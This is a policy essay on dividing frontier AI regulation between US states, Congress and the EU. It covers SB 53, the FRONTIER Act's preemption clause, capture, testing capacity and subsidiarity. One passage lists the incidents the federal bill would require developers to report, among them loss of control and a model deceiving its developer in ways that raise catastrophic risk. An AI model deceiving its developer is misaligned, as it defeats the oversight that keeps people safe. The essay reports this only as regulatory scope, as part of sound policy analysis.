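A company's threat to leave a state gives it leverage only if leaving would free it from the state's rule. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered developers doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. A developer would have had to give up its Californian customers to escape it.

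The threat to move is stronger against rules that depend on where the company is. If state inspectors have authority only over offices in California, moving the offices out of state ends the inspections. Moving would still be expensive. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees in the state, a quarter of them refuse to move, and replacing each costs $1 million. The move then costs $1 billion, not counting new offices. If the rule costs $50 million a year, the developer needs 20 years to recover that money.

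Companies can also apply pressure less expensively by putting the next office or data center elsewhere, or by moving the legal headquarters while most of the engineers stay. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then announced in 2023 that Palo Alto would be its engineering headquarters. A move like that causes the governor some embarrassment and costs the state some tax revenue, but it leaves much of the workforce within reach of state law.

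So the few frontier developers probably couldn't credibly threaten to leave California over a modest rule on testing or disclosure. But Engel's surveys suggest that officials may give in anyway, and with so few developers, each threat would get a lot of attention. Developers couldn't escape a national rule by moving to another state, but they could still warn that they might move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals.

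### Capture

Regulators are captured when they serve the industry they oversee at the public's expense. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* that a single interest would find it harder to dominate a large republic than a small one. His argument favors national oversight, especially if the alternative is a state where the developers are major employers. But if a company has to win over only a single national agency, it can concentrate its money and lobbyists there.

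*Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, 2000) presents a theoretical model in which either level of government could be easier to capture, depending on conditions such as how well informed voters are and how competitive elections are. Voters probably know little about frontier testing at any level, so the model gives no strong reason to prefer one.

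Having several regulators can protect against capture, but it also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose a developer has a 30 percent chance of capturing any one agency. If a single national agency decides whether a dangerous model can be released, the developer succeeds 30 percent of the time. If two state agencies can also block the release, and the chances are independent, the developer captures all three less than 3 percent of the time. But if each agency also has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, the chance that at least one does so rises from 10 percent with one agency to 27 percent with three.

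The benefit is smaller if all three agencies rely on the same information from the developer. Dependence on a company can weaken even an experienced national agency. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later listed poor federal oversight among the causes. AI agencies that rely on developers to share models voluntarily face a similar danger, since they might lose access to the next model after an embarrassing report.

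### Who can test a frontier model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Under California's new frontier AI law, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and New York's new law sets up an office in the state's financial regulator.

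| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, by its own account in 2025 | No testing laboratory under either law |
| Access to developers | Voluntary agreements, including models before release | Voluntary agreements, including models before release | Documents and incident reports that the law requires |
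| Classified knowledge | Cooperation with defense, energy and intelligence agencies | Cooperation with British security agencies | Only what federal officials choose to share |

Britain has about a fifth of America's population, but its institute had far more dedicated money than the American one started with, so governing a larger territory does not guarantee a more capable agency. The table also shows that different bodies hold the technical skill and the legal power. The two national institutes can test a model only with the developer's consent, while the states can demand documents but have no laboratory to check the claims in them.

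Classified knowledge is the federal government's hardest advantage for a state to copy. In 2025, Anthropic described working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a bomb takes classified knowledge of how bombs work. Testing for biological weapons relies more on published science, so a state could hire people to do some of it, but it would know less about which groups were trying to obtain such weapons.

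States can build strong technical agencies when they have steady funding and a large market. Engineers at California's Air Resources Board helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, which the company admitted in 2015. But those engineers could obtain the cars and test them, whereas a state agency can't buy a frontier model before its release or rebuild it from the public version.

Repeating the work in every state would also be wasteful. If a competent testing team needs 30 specialists at $500,000 each, it costs $15 million a year. Fifty teams would cost $750 million a year and need 1,500 specialists, and there may not be that many outside the companies. States could instead hire independent evaluators, or rely on CAISI's results if CAISI published them in enough detail.

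This comparison favors a national body for testing, but it doesn't show that the same body should have every other function. The Office of Emergency Services needs no secret information to receive an incident report or alert a hospital. An attorney general can prove in court that a company broke its published safety plan without running the model.

### When the higher level does nothing

The national government may be best suited to a function and still not perform it. Congress, for example, had passed no general frontier AI law by early October 2026. Frazier holds that such inaction gives the states no additional power, and his point about consent supports this view. Voters in every state can punish Congress for doing too little about AI. But if Californians could act for the whole country whenever Congress was slow, the largest states would gain power from every national deadlock.

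Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, think that California has a responsibility to act. Engel made a more general argument in *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* (2006), defending overlapping authority partly because one level of government can step in when the other fails. On this view, a state rule is fairly compared with the protection people would have without it, which may be none.

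In the step two example, any strictness between 0 and 100 was better than no rule, including the strict state's choice of 71. But if the cost to outsiders were twice as high and the strict state's own cost stayed the same, that state would still choose 71, even though any rule above about 67 would do more harm than good. An imperfect rule can therefore be worse than none if the state that sets it overlooks most of its cost.

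A state rule could also delay a better national one by making the problem seem less urgent. Suppose a national law would be worth $100 million a year and has a 20 percent chance of passing each year, for an expected wait of five years. A state rule worth $30 million a year would bring $150 million over that wait if it didn't affect the chance of a national law. If it cut that chance to 10 percent, the expected wait would grow to ten years. The state rule would then bring $300 million, but the five extra years without a national law would cost $500 million. In this example, the state should act only if the yearly chance of a national law would stay above about 14 percent.

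The history of car pollution suggests that state action can help bring about federal rules. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985), in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, argue that carmakers accepted federal emissions rules in the 1960s because they feared a growing number of different and stricter state ones. AI developers might press Congress for a national law for the same reason. They might also press for a law that displaces state rules and puts very little in their place, so the law's content matters as much as its passage.

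Frazier's position is the better policy only if state rules burden outsiders more than they protect them, or make a good national law much less likely. Congress also has to be able to act before the worst harms occur. That is plausible for a risk that builds slowly and leaves evidence along the way, but much less so for a pandemic, because a law passed afterward can't undo the deaths.

The case for state action depends on the state's rule working in practice. The state must be able to understand what developers report, and developers must not be able to escape the rule by moving. The rule's total benefits must also exceed its total costs, including costs to people who can't vote in the state. Requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents can meet these conditions fairly easily. A state limit on how developers train models would need much stronger evidence, because the state has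 little ability to detect a mistake.

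## The steps applied to the United States

U.S. states have written nearly all the binding law on frontier AI, while Congress and the president have argued over whether to stop them. By early December 2026, three state legislatures, but not Congress, had passed laws on catastrophic risk, which in these laws means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage.

### The position in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to warn the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and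 a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. Of the three, only SB 315 requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or house. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how Congress treated earlier technologies, explain that the act also required the companies that build such systems to document them and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies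 on notices.

President Trump wants a single federal standard. His Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be overridden wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that preempting state laws, or displacing them with national law, will require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

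In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

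Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan published a plan to turn this clause into a national minimum that states may exceed. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

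After the November elections, Trahan's party, the Democrats, will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join them. The president could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

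### Five functions

The table applies the three steps to five functions. The middle column shows the level the method selects if both levels are willing to act.

| Function | Level the method selects | Who acts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk plans and audits | National, with states helping to enforce | States, under the three frontier laws |
| Incident reports | National for finding patterns, state for local investigation | States |
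| Chatbots and minors | State | States |
| Employment decisions | State, in addition to national bans on discrimination | States, with federal opposition to Colorado's first law |
| Data-center siting | Local or state for land and water, national for shared grids | Local and state governments for sites, federal regulators for wholesale power |

Plans and audits protect anyone a model could injure. The country doesn't contain all of those people, but it contains far more of them than any state does. One plan or one audit can also serve every state, and the federal government has better technical resources than the states, as concluded in step three. The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A state could hardly use this power well, because if California halted a model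 this way, its officials would be deciding for users everywhere.

The bill's rules for incident reports come close to the division in step one. Developers would report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the same reports. The national office would see patterns across the country, and states would know what had happened to their own residents. But the bill's short list of critical incidents covers only stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Regular bad advice from a medical chatbot would not normally count.

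States are the right level of government to regulate minors' use of chatbots, as long as they can control what companies offer inside their borders. Since January 2026, California has required companion-chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. The FRONTIER Act leaves such laws in place.

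A Utah bill shows why it helps to separate this function from the others. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under the method, Utah has a lasting claim to require the child protection plan because it protects Utah's children, but its claim to require the safety plan lasts only until there is a good national requirement.

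Employment decisions also belong with the states, since Colorado can protect people who apply for jobs there whatever Utah does. National bans on discrimination already apply, but they rest on a right that every citizen has rather than on spillovers. Colorado's first law did create a cost spillover, because its duties on developers reached companies that sell hiring software across the country. The new law's duty to give notice is easier to confine to one state, but that doesn't make the law better. Broadband Breakfast quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements". If so, applicants in Colorado lose most from the change, and they can vote on it.

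The current division of authority over data centers is also roughly right. Counties and cities decide how land is used, states regulate most utilities, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale markets such as PJM, where one county's decision can raise bills in other states. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked the commission to consider national rules for connecting very large users to the transmission grid. The method supports national rules for connecting data centers to the grid but not for choosing their sites. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

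Executive Order 14365 told White House advisers to draft a law preempting state AI rules, but to exempt those on child safety and most of those on data-center infrastructure. It made no such exception for employment.

### Why states legislated on catastrophic risk

On two subjects in the table, the states and the federal government have each acted where the other is better suited. Catastrophic risk is the harm least likely to stay within one state's borders, yet California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on it. Meanwhile, the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law on hiring and similar decisions, where the case for national control is much weaker.

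*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's view that states stepped in because Congress had not acted. This is the simplest explanation, but it doesn't explain why a state would take on the burden of regulating when most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. In the step two example, a host state that counted only its own residents chose a strictness of about 2 out of 100.

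The content of the laws makes them less surprising, because states mostly acted on catastrophic risk in the ways that cost them least. Publishing a plan and reporting an incident cost a developer very little compared with a training run, so California could adopt SB 53 without much risk to its most valuable industry. Its governor had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in 2024. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that could have blocked the release of dangerous models, but the final law is much closer to California's.

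States may also write laws to influence Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that a state might want to force federal action, show that an approach works, or strengthen its position in later bargaining. Something like this seems to have happened with the FRONTIER Act. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. Its 72-hour deadline matches New York's. The states did serve as laboratories, but they showed only that legislators could pass such a law and developers could comply with it, and nobody can yet tell whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

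Under this method, these laws are therefore acceptable substitutes for a national one, but each later law has to add something, because a second state gains nothing by requiring a plan that a developer has already published for California. New York's law added a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois's added audits.

Another attorney general with the power to sue also makes enforcement more likely, especially if California's is reluctant to offend a major employer. If each attorney general had a 60 percent chance of acting on a violation and they decided independently, the chance that at least one of three would act would be about 94 percent. The real gain is smaller because all three would rely on much of the same evidence, so their decisions would not be fully independent.

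### Ways to share a function

The states can keep a role in a function assigned to the national government. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has rarely displaced state law across a whole policy area. It has usually divided the work with the states, and where it has displaced state rules, it has usually supplied a federal one. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress forbid states to legislate in a field without also regulating the private companies or people in it.

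| Form | Example | Does it correct state rules that are too weak? | Does it limit costs to other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preemption | Air travel | Only if the national rule is strong | Yes |
| National rule that states help enforce | Food labels | Only if the national rule is strong, but weak federal enforcement matters less | Yes |
| Waiver for one state | California's car emissions | Partly | Partly, by allowing only two standards |
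| Floor | Minimum wage | Yes, up to the floor | No |
| Ceiling | The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws | No | Yes, above the ceiling |
| Interstate compact | Life insurance | Yes, among members | Yes, among members |

Air travel is the clearest case for full preemption. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian planes flying under separate rules. In 1978, Congress barred states from regulating airline fares, routes and services. An airplane cannot follow different traffic rules over each state, and passengers in one state gain little from having their own rules.

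Food labeling is a closer match to frontier AI. In the late 1980s, many states were considering labeling laws, and food companies asked Congress for a single rule. State leaders feared that it would be weak and that federal officials would enforce it from far away. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. Companies could print one label for the whole country, and states could act against misleading labels without waiting for the federal government.

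The FRONTIER Act borrows this arrangement. A state attorney general who opts in could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general could join the state's case, or put it on hold by bringing a federal case over the same violations. This protects against a passive federal government, but less well against a federal government that files a weak case to block a strong state case. The hold would end if the federal case fails without a binding decision on the merits.

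California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and New York and Pennsylvania later considered their own. As a compromise, Congress displaced state rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry came to accept two standards but not more. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standard, so it can spread without creating a third.

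A similar waiver for AI would let California, where many developers work, keep a stricter rule. But a waiver limits cost spillovers only when companies can make a separate product for each standard, as carmakers can. If a rule changed how a developer trained its model, California's standard would in effect apply to everyone. Waivers are also politically fragile. In 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's, including the one for its plan to phase out new gasoline cars.

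Under a compact, states write a common rule themselves. More than 40 states belong to a compact on life insurance and similar products that lets a company file a product once and sell it in all of them. Members can correct spillovers among themselves without waiting for Congress, though the Constitution requires Congress to approve some compacts. But no state has to join, and California and New York have stayed out of the insurance compact. An AI compact without California would still cover products sold in the member states, but its members would have little access to the developers' offices and staff.

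### Floors, ceilings and the quality of the national rule

A floor, a national standard that states may exceed but not go below, corrects state rules that are too weak. It does not limit cost spillovers, because a strict state can still impose its rule on a product that everyone uses. A ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed, limits those spillovers but does not correct weak rules. Full preemption acts as both a floor and a ceiling.

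Whether full preemption or a floor is better depends on how good the national rule is, and the scale from step two roughly shows how much. The best strictness on that scale was 50, and a state without developers chose 71. A developer that sells one model everywhere and follows the strictest rule that applies would follow the national rule under full preemption and the state's rule of 71 under a floor.

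| National rule | Part of the possible gain lost under full preemption | Part lost under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77% | 18% |
| 29 | 18% | 18% |
| 40 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 0% | 18% |

A floor and full preemption work equally well when the national rule is 29, which is as far below the best level as 71 is above it. People are better off with a floor if Congress would choose a rule weaker than 29, and with full preemption if it would choose one between 29 and 71. Step two put the host country's own choice at about 6, which favors a floor, but that number came from guesses about who bears the costs. A much stricter state would also change the result, because with a national rule of 6, a floor does worse than full preemption if any state goes above 94.

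So a person can reasonably want full preemption under one bill and a floor under another. The weaker the law someone expects Congress to write, the more they have to fear from a ceiling. Much of the argument framed as a dispute about federalism is a disagreement about what Congress will do.

The calculation applies to rules that change a product for everyone. If a company can comply in one state alone, a floor places almost no burden on the others. For example, Utah could require strict age checks on chatbots without changing the product for Ohio's teenagers.

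### What Section 9 would displace

On this reasoning, Congress should be most willing to impose a ceiling on state rules about training and release, because those have the largest cost spillovers, and least willing to impose one on rules about documents and reports. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite. It covers disclosures, audits and incident reports, but it seems not to cover a state ban on releasing a dangerous model unless the ban depends on an outside assessment, a certification or some other approval.

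A court could still find that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme. The bill's protection for state rules on the use of AI also doesn't cover obligations on developers about training or release, though a state law without that protection isn't necessarily forbidden. The bill's limits on who may halt a model for imminent catastrophic risk apply only to federal officials.

The sponsors drew the line between federal and state authority by function rather than by spillovers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause displaces state law only in the functions that the bill takes on. This follows the historical pattern in Fu and Phillips-Robins and avoids leaving a function with nobody in charge.

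Even so, the clause could leave a gap in incident reporting. The bill requires reports only of critical incidents, but the area closed to the states includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A literal reading could void a state law that requires a developer to report that its medical chatbot has been harming adults, even though no federal duty would replace it. The area's title refers to frontier AI, so a court might read the area more narrowly. A state could also put the reporting duty on hospitals, because the bill protects rules for organizations that use AI.

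The word "new" also creates doubt, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. But the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, and the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

The bill also displaces state law outside Section 9. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If a catastrophe happened, people could not sue that organization under state law. They could bring only a federal claim for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt an auditor. But liability is one of the eight functions in step one, and the bill would replace these organizations' liability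 under state law with a very narrow federal claim.

Trahan's plan for a floor suits documents and reports well. If New York requires a report within 48 hours and the federal government allows 72, a developer can meet both deadlines by sending the same report within 48. Audits need more care because qualified auditors are scarce. If an audit costs $4 million and ten states each require their own, the developer pays $40 million for what may be nearly the same information. A floor could avoid this by requiring every state to accept one audit that meets the strictest standard.

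Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Recursive self-improvement is a strong candidate for a national rule because a state can learn about it only from the developer and any danger would reach everyone.

### The case for one standard

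The trade group CCIA and the White House both want a single national standard. Their case is strongest for model development. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that this is a national market with large savings from scale, because a developer spends heavily once and then serves each additional customer cheaply. Frazier's point about training runs leads to the same conclusion. Support comes from both parties. In a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty sets of rules.

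At a panel on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a moderate case for preemption. Keith quotes him as saying that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonized national approach is what matters. He worried that states would define AI products differently and that small companies would withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. His best example was online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. A company can't always solve this by treating each state separately, because both duties may apply to the same user. A national rule on how to verify age would help, and states could still decide which products require age checks.

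CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These totals show a lot of activity but not much conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 and found most of them narrow. Twenty-two states dealt with sexual images and seventeen with political advertising. In September 2025, they judged that the feared chaos had not arrived. Three frontier laws have followed. They differ in deadlines and audits, but a developer can comply with all of them at once. CCIA's argument is stronger when applied to the future, since nothing now prevents future laws from contradicting one another.

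Congress has acted on that kind of fear before. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred such state requirements and set a much weaker national standard. About half the states had similar proposals pending, and most experts thought the food posed no additional risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue from this case that Congress can respond quickly to a bad state rule, so it doesn't need to preempt good ones in advance. The frontier laws also differ from Vermont's in that experts do not broadly agree that there is no danger.

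Companies that want a single regulator may also come to regret it. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both national bodies with deep expertise, of slowing innovation too much. When one agency regulates a whole market, no state can try a lighter rule and show that it is safe.

### The case for state protections

EPIC makes two arguments. The legal one is that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law without authority from Congress. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, made this objection within days of Executive Order 14365, and EPIC repeated it in comments on the FTC's proposal. It is a strong argument against the administration's methods, but it doesn't show that Congress would be wrong to preempt state law.

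EPIC also argues that people would lose protections they already have. Opponents of the June draft said the same. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Butler does not oppose national law as such. He told the panel that Congress should match the strongest protections in the states, and that courts could then settle direct contradictions between state and federal rules in the usual way.

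However, the strongest protections come from different states. One state might require incident reports within 24 hours, another an audit every three months, and a third fines of $10 million a day. If each legislature accepted one strict rule and was lenient about the rest, a national law with all three would be stricter than anything voters in any state had approved, and nobody would have weighed the total cost.

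### A division by type of harm

On the same panel, Fiefia argued for dividing authority by type of harm, with states keeping authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government dealing with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is the closest of the three positions to externality matching. Fiefia is a Republican who has fought his own party's White House over the issue, and he joined 202 other state lawmakers in a June letter against the three-year freeze.

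His list needs some changes. Step one assigned fraud to the national level when the criminals are in another state, and many deepfakes come from tools and websites abroad. His own HB 286 also covers catastrophic risk, which he would assign to the federal government. He can defend that part of the bill as a temporary measure, but then Utah should be willing to drop it once an adequate federal law exists.

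Fiefia also objected to the length of the proposed freeze, since three years is "a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. Section 9 of the July bill has no end date, which makes Fiefia's objection stronger. The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds that decide which developers it covers, but not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

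None of the three panelists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, though Schruers expected some progress. Until such a law passes, the states will remain responsible for the function they are least suited to perform.

### Who decides what is "more protective"

A federal floor leaves stricter state laws in force, so someone has to decide which laws are stricter. This is easy when two laws differ in only one respect. For example, a 48-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one. The comparison is harder for most laws because they differ in several respects, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already do.

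Whether California's SB 53 is more protective than the federal bill depends on the developer. For developers that have trained models above the threshold, SB 53 requires a published safety plan starting at $500 million in yearly revenue, while the federal bill would require one starting at $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in spending must therefore publish a plan under SB 53 but would not have to under the federal bill. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need a plan only under the federal bill.

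One solution is to compare the laws clause by clause and keep whichever clause is stricter. This is simple, but it produces the same accumulation of strict rules as Butler's proposal. The other is to compare each law as a whole, which respects the bargain each legislature made but requires someone to decide how many days of delay an extra audit is worth. Sometimes it isn't clear which rule is more protective. A state law that makes developers publish detailed test results gives researchers more to check, but it may also help an attacker. The federal bill lets developers remove such details, and either side could call its own rule more protective.

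Courts would decide by default. They are independent but slow, and two courts could disagree about the same law. Even the June draft left room for disagreement. DLA Piper thought the draft's wording could displace all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not override state laws such as Illinois's.

Congress could instead give the decision to the new under secretary, who would have the technical staff. But the secretary of commerce would appoint that official, so a president who opposes state AI laws could use the test to remove them. The state could also decide for itself, but few legislatures would admit that their own law is the weaker one.

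The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. California first determines whether its car standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver allowing those standards unless it finds the determination arbitrary or one of a few other grounds for denial applies. Federal medical privacy rules instead let stricter state laws stand and list what counts as stricter, such as giving patients more access to their own records. A similar list for frontier AI could include shorter deadlines, more kinds of incidents and more independent auditors, and it would leave courts with fewer hard comparisons.

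SB 53 already contains a version of this test in the other direction. If California's Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's own, developers can comply with California law by following the federal rule. A developer would then file one report, and California could withdraw its approval if the federal rule became weaker. Congress could include the same arrangement for every state in a federal floor, with a deadline for each decision and a right to appeal to one designated court.

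## The steps applied to the European Union and other federations

The European Union already has one AI law for its whole territory, while the US Congress has not passed an equivalent. The AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member states, which together have about 450 million people. Subsidiarity is a legal requirement in the Union, so its lawmakers had to explain why the member states could not achieve the Act's aims themselves.

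### Subsidiarity as a legal test

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union limits the Union in three ways. Under conferral, it can act only where the member states have given it authority by treaty. Under subsidiarity, it should use that authority only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim of a proposed law and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". Under proportionality, the law must go no further than its aim requires. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, subsidiarity applies in fields where the Union shares power with its members, such as the single market, consumer protection and the environment.

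A proposal must pass both halves of the subsidiarity test. If national offices already collect reports of hospital AI failures adequately, the Union may not take over that work just because a single office would be cheaper. The words "scale or effects" also resemble the two reasons economists give for central action, economies of scale and spillovers.

Proportionality limits how much the Union may do once it has a reason to act. Suppose only a Union body could properly test whether a model helps people make pathogens. Subsidiarity would allow a Union law on such tests, but a law that also made every school with a homework app repeat them would fail proportionality.

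The European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016), which is part of the treaties, sets out the procedure. The European Commission, which proposes most Union laws, must send each draft to the national parliaments with a detailed statement of why Union action is better, supported by numbers where possible. Each parliament then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal objection that the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, split equally between its chambers if it has two.

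If the objections represent at least 18 of the 54 votes, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review the draft and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. For proposals on police and criminal justice, 14 votes are enough. Objections to an ordinary law that reach 28 votes trigger an "orange card". If the Commission then keeps its draft, either 15 of the 27 governments or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can stop it.

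National parliaments have issued three yellow cards and no orange card. The Commission withdrew the first proposal, on the right to strike, in 2012, but denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. It kept the other two, on a European public prosecutor and on workers sent abroad by their employers. Parliaments object fairly often, but rarely to the same draft. The Commission reported that they sent 16 reasoned opinions in 2021, with no more than three on any one proposal.

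### How strictly the Court applies the test

The Court of Justice can annul a law that breaches subsidiarity. As of 2021, it had never done so, according to a working paper that the European Parliament cites. The Court gives lawmakers wide discretion and mostly checks whether they could reasonably conclude, from a detailed statement, that the Union would do better than the member states. In some earlier cases, the Court accepted reasons that were clear from the law's introductory recitals.

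The EU Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* is a useful precedent for AI because the law in that case also had two aims. A directive banned flavored cigarettes, both to improve the single market in tobacco and to protect health. An article in The Conservative, a partisan magazine, points out that the Court accepted that member states might be better placed to achieve the health aim. But it treated the two aims as interdependent and upheld the ban. If the market aim can support a whole law, lawmakers may never have to show that the harm crosses a border.

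Conferral has been a stronger limit in practice. In 2000, the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the Union's power over the single market did not extend to such a broad ban.

A pending case could make the subsidiarity test more demanding. In 2024, 60 of the 577 members of the French National Assembly used the protocol to challenge an EU asylum law, the first such action by a national parliament. The Court of Justice of the European Union's June press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), reports that Advocate General Ćapeta recommended dismissing the case. She also argued that a parliament bringing this kind of action may complain only about subsidiarity, so a parliament that merely finds a law too burdensome would need another route. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning their deliberations.

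Ćapeta's most important point for AI is that harmonization, the replacement of different national rules with common ones, is a tool and should not be the goal of a law. No member state can harmonize the laws of 27 countries by itself, so every proposal would pass the first half of the test if lawmakers could name harmonization as their aim. She wants the Court to require a specific explanation of why each law needs Union action.

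### The Commission's case for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was the first draft of the AI Act. The Commission argued on subsidiarity grounds that AI can be part of any product or service that moves around the single market, so member states could not regulate it effectively alone. It also expected differing national rules to obstruct trade, create legal uncertainty and fail to protect people's safety and rights across the Union.

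The European Union's argument for the AI Act is mainly about the cost of divergent rules. The first recital of the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, states that the law's purpose is to improve the internal market and that it would prevent member states from restricting AI unless it explicitly authorized them to. The final version, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, keeps this rule.

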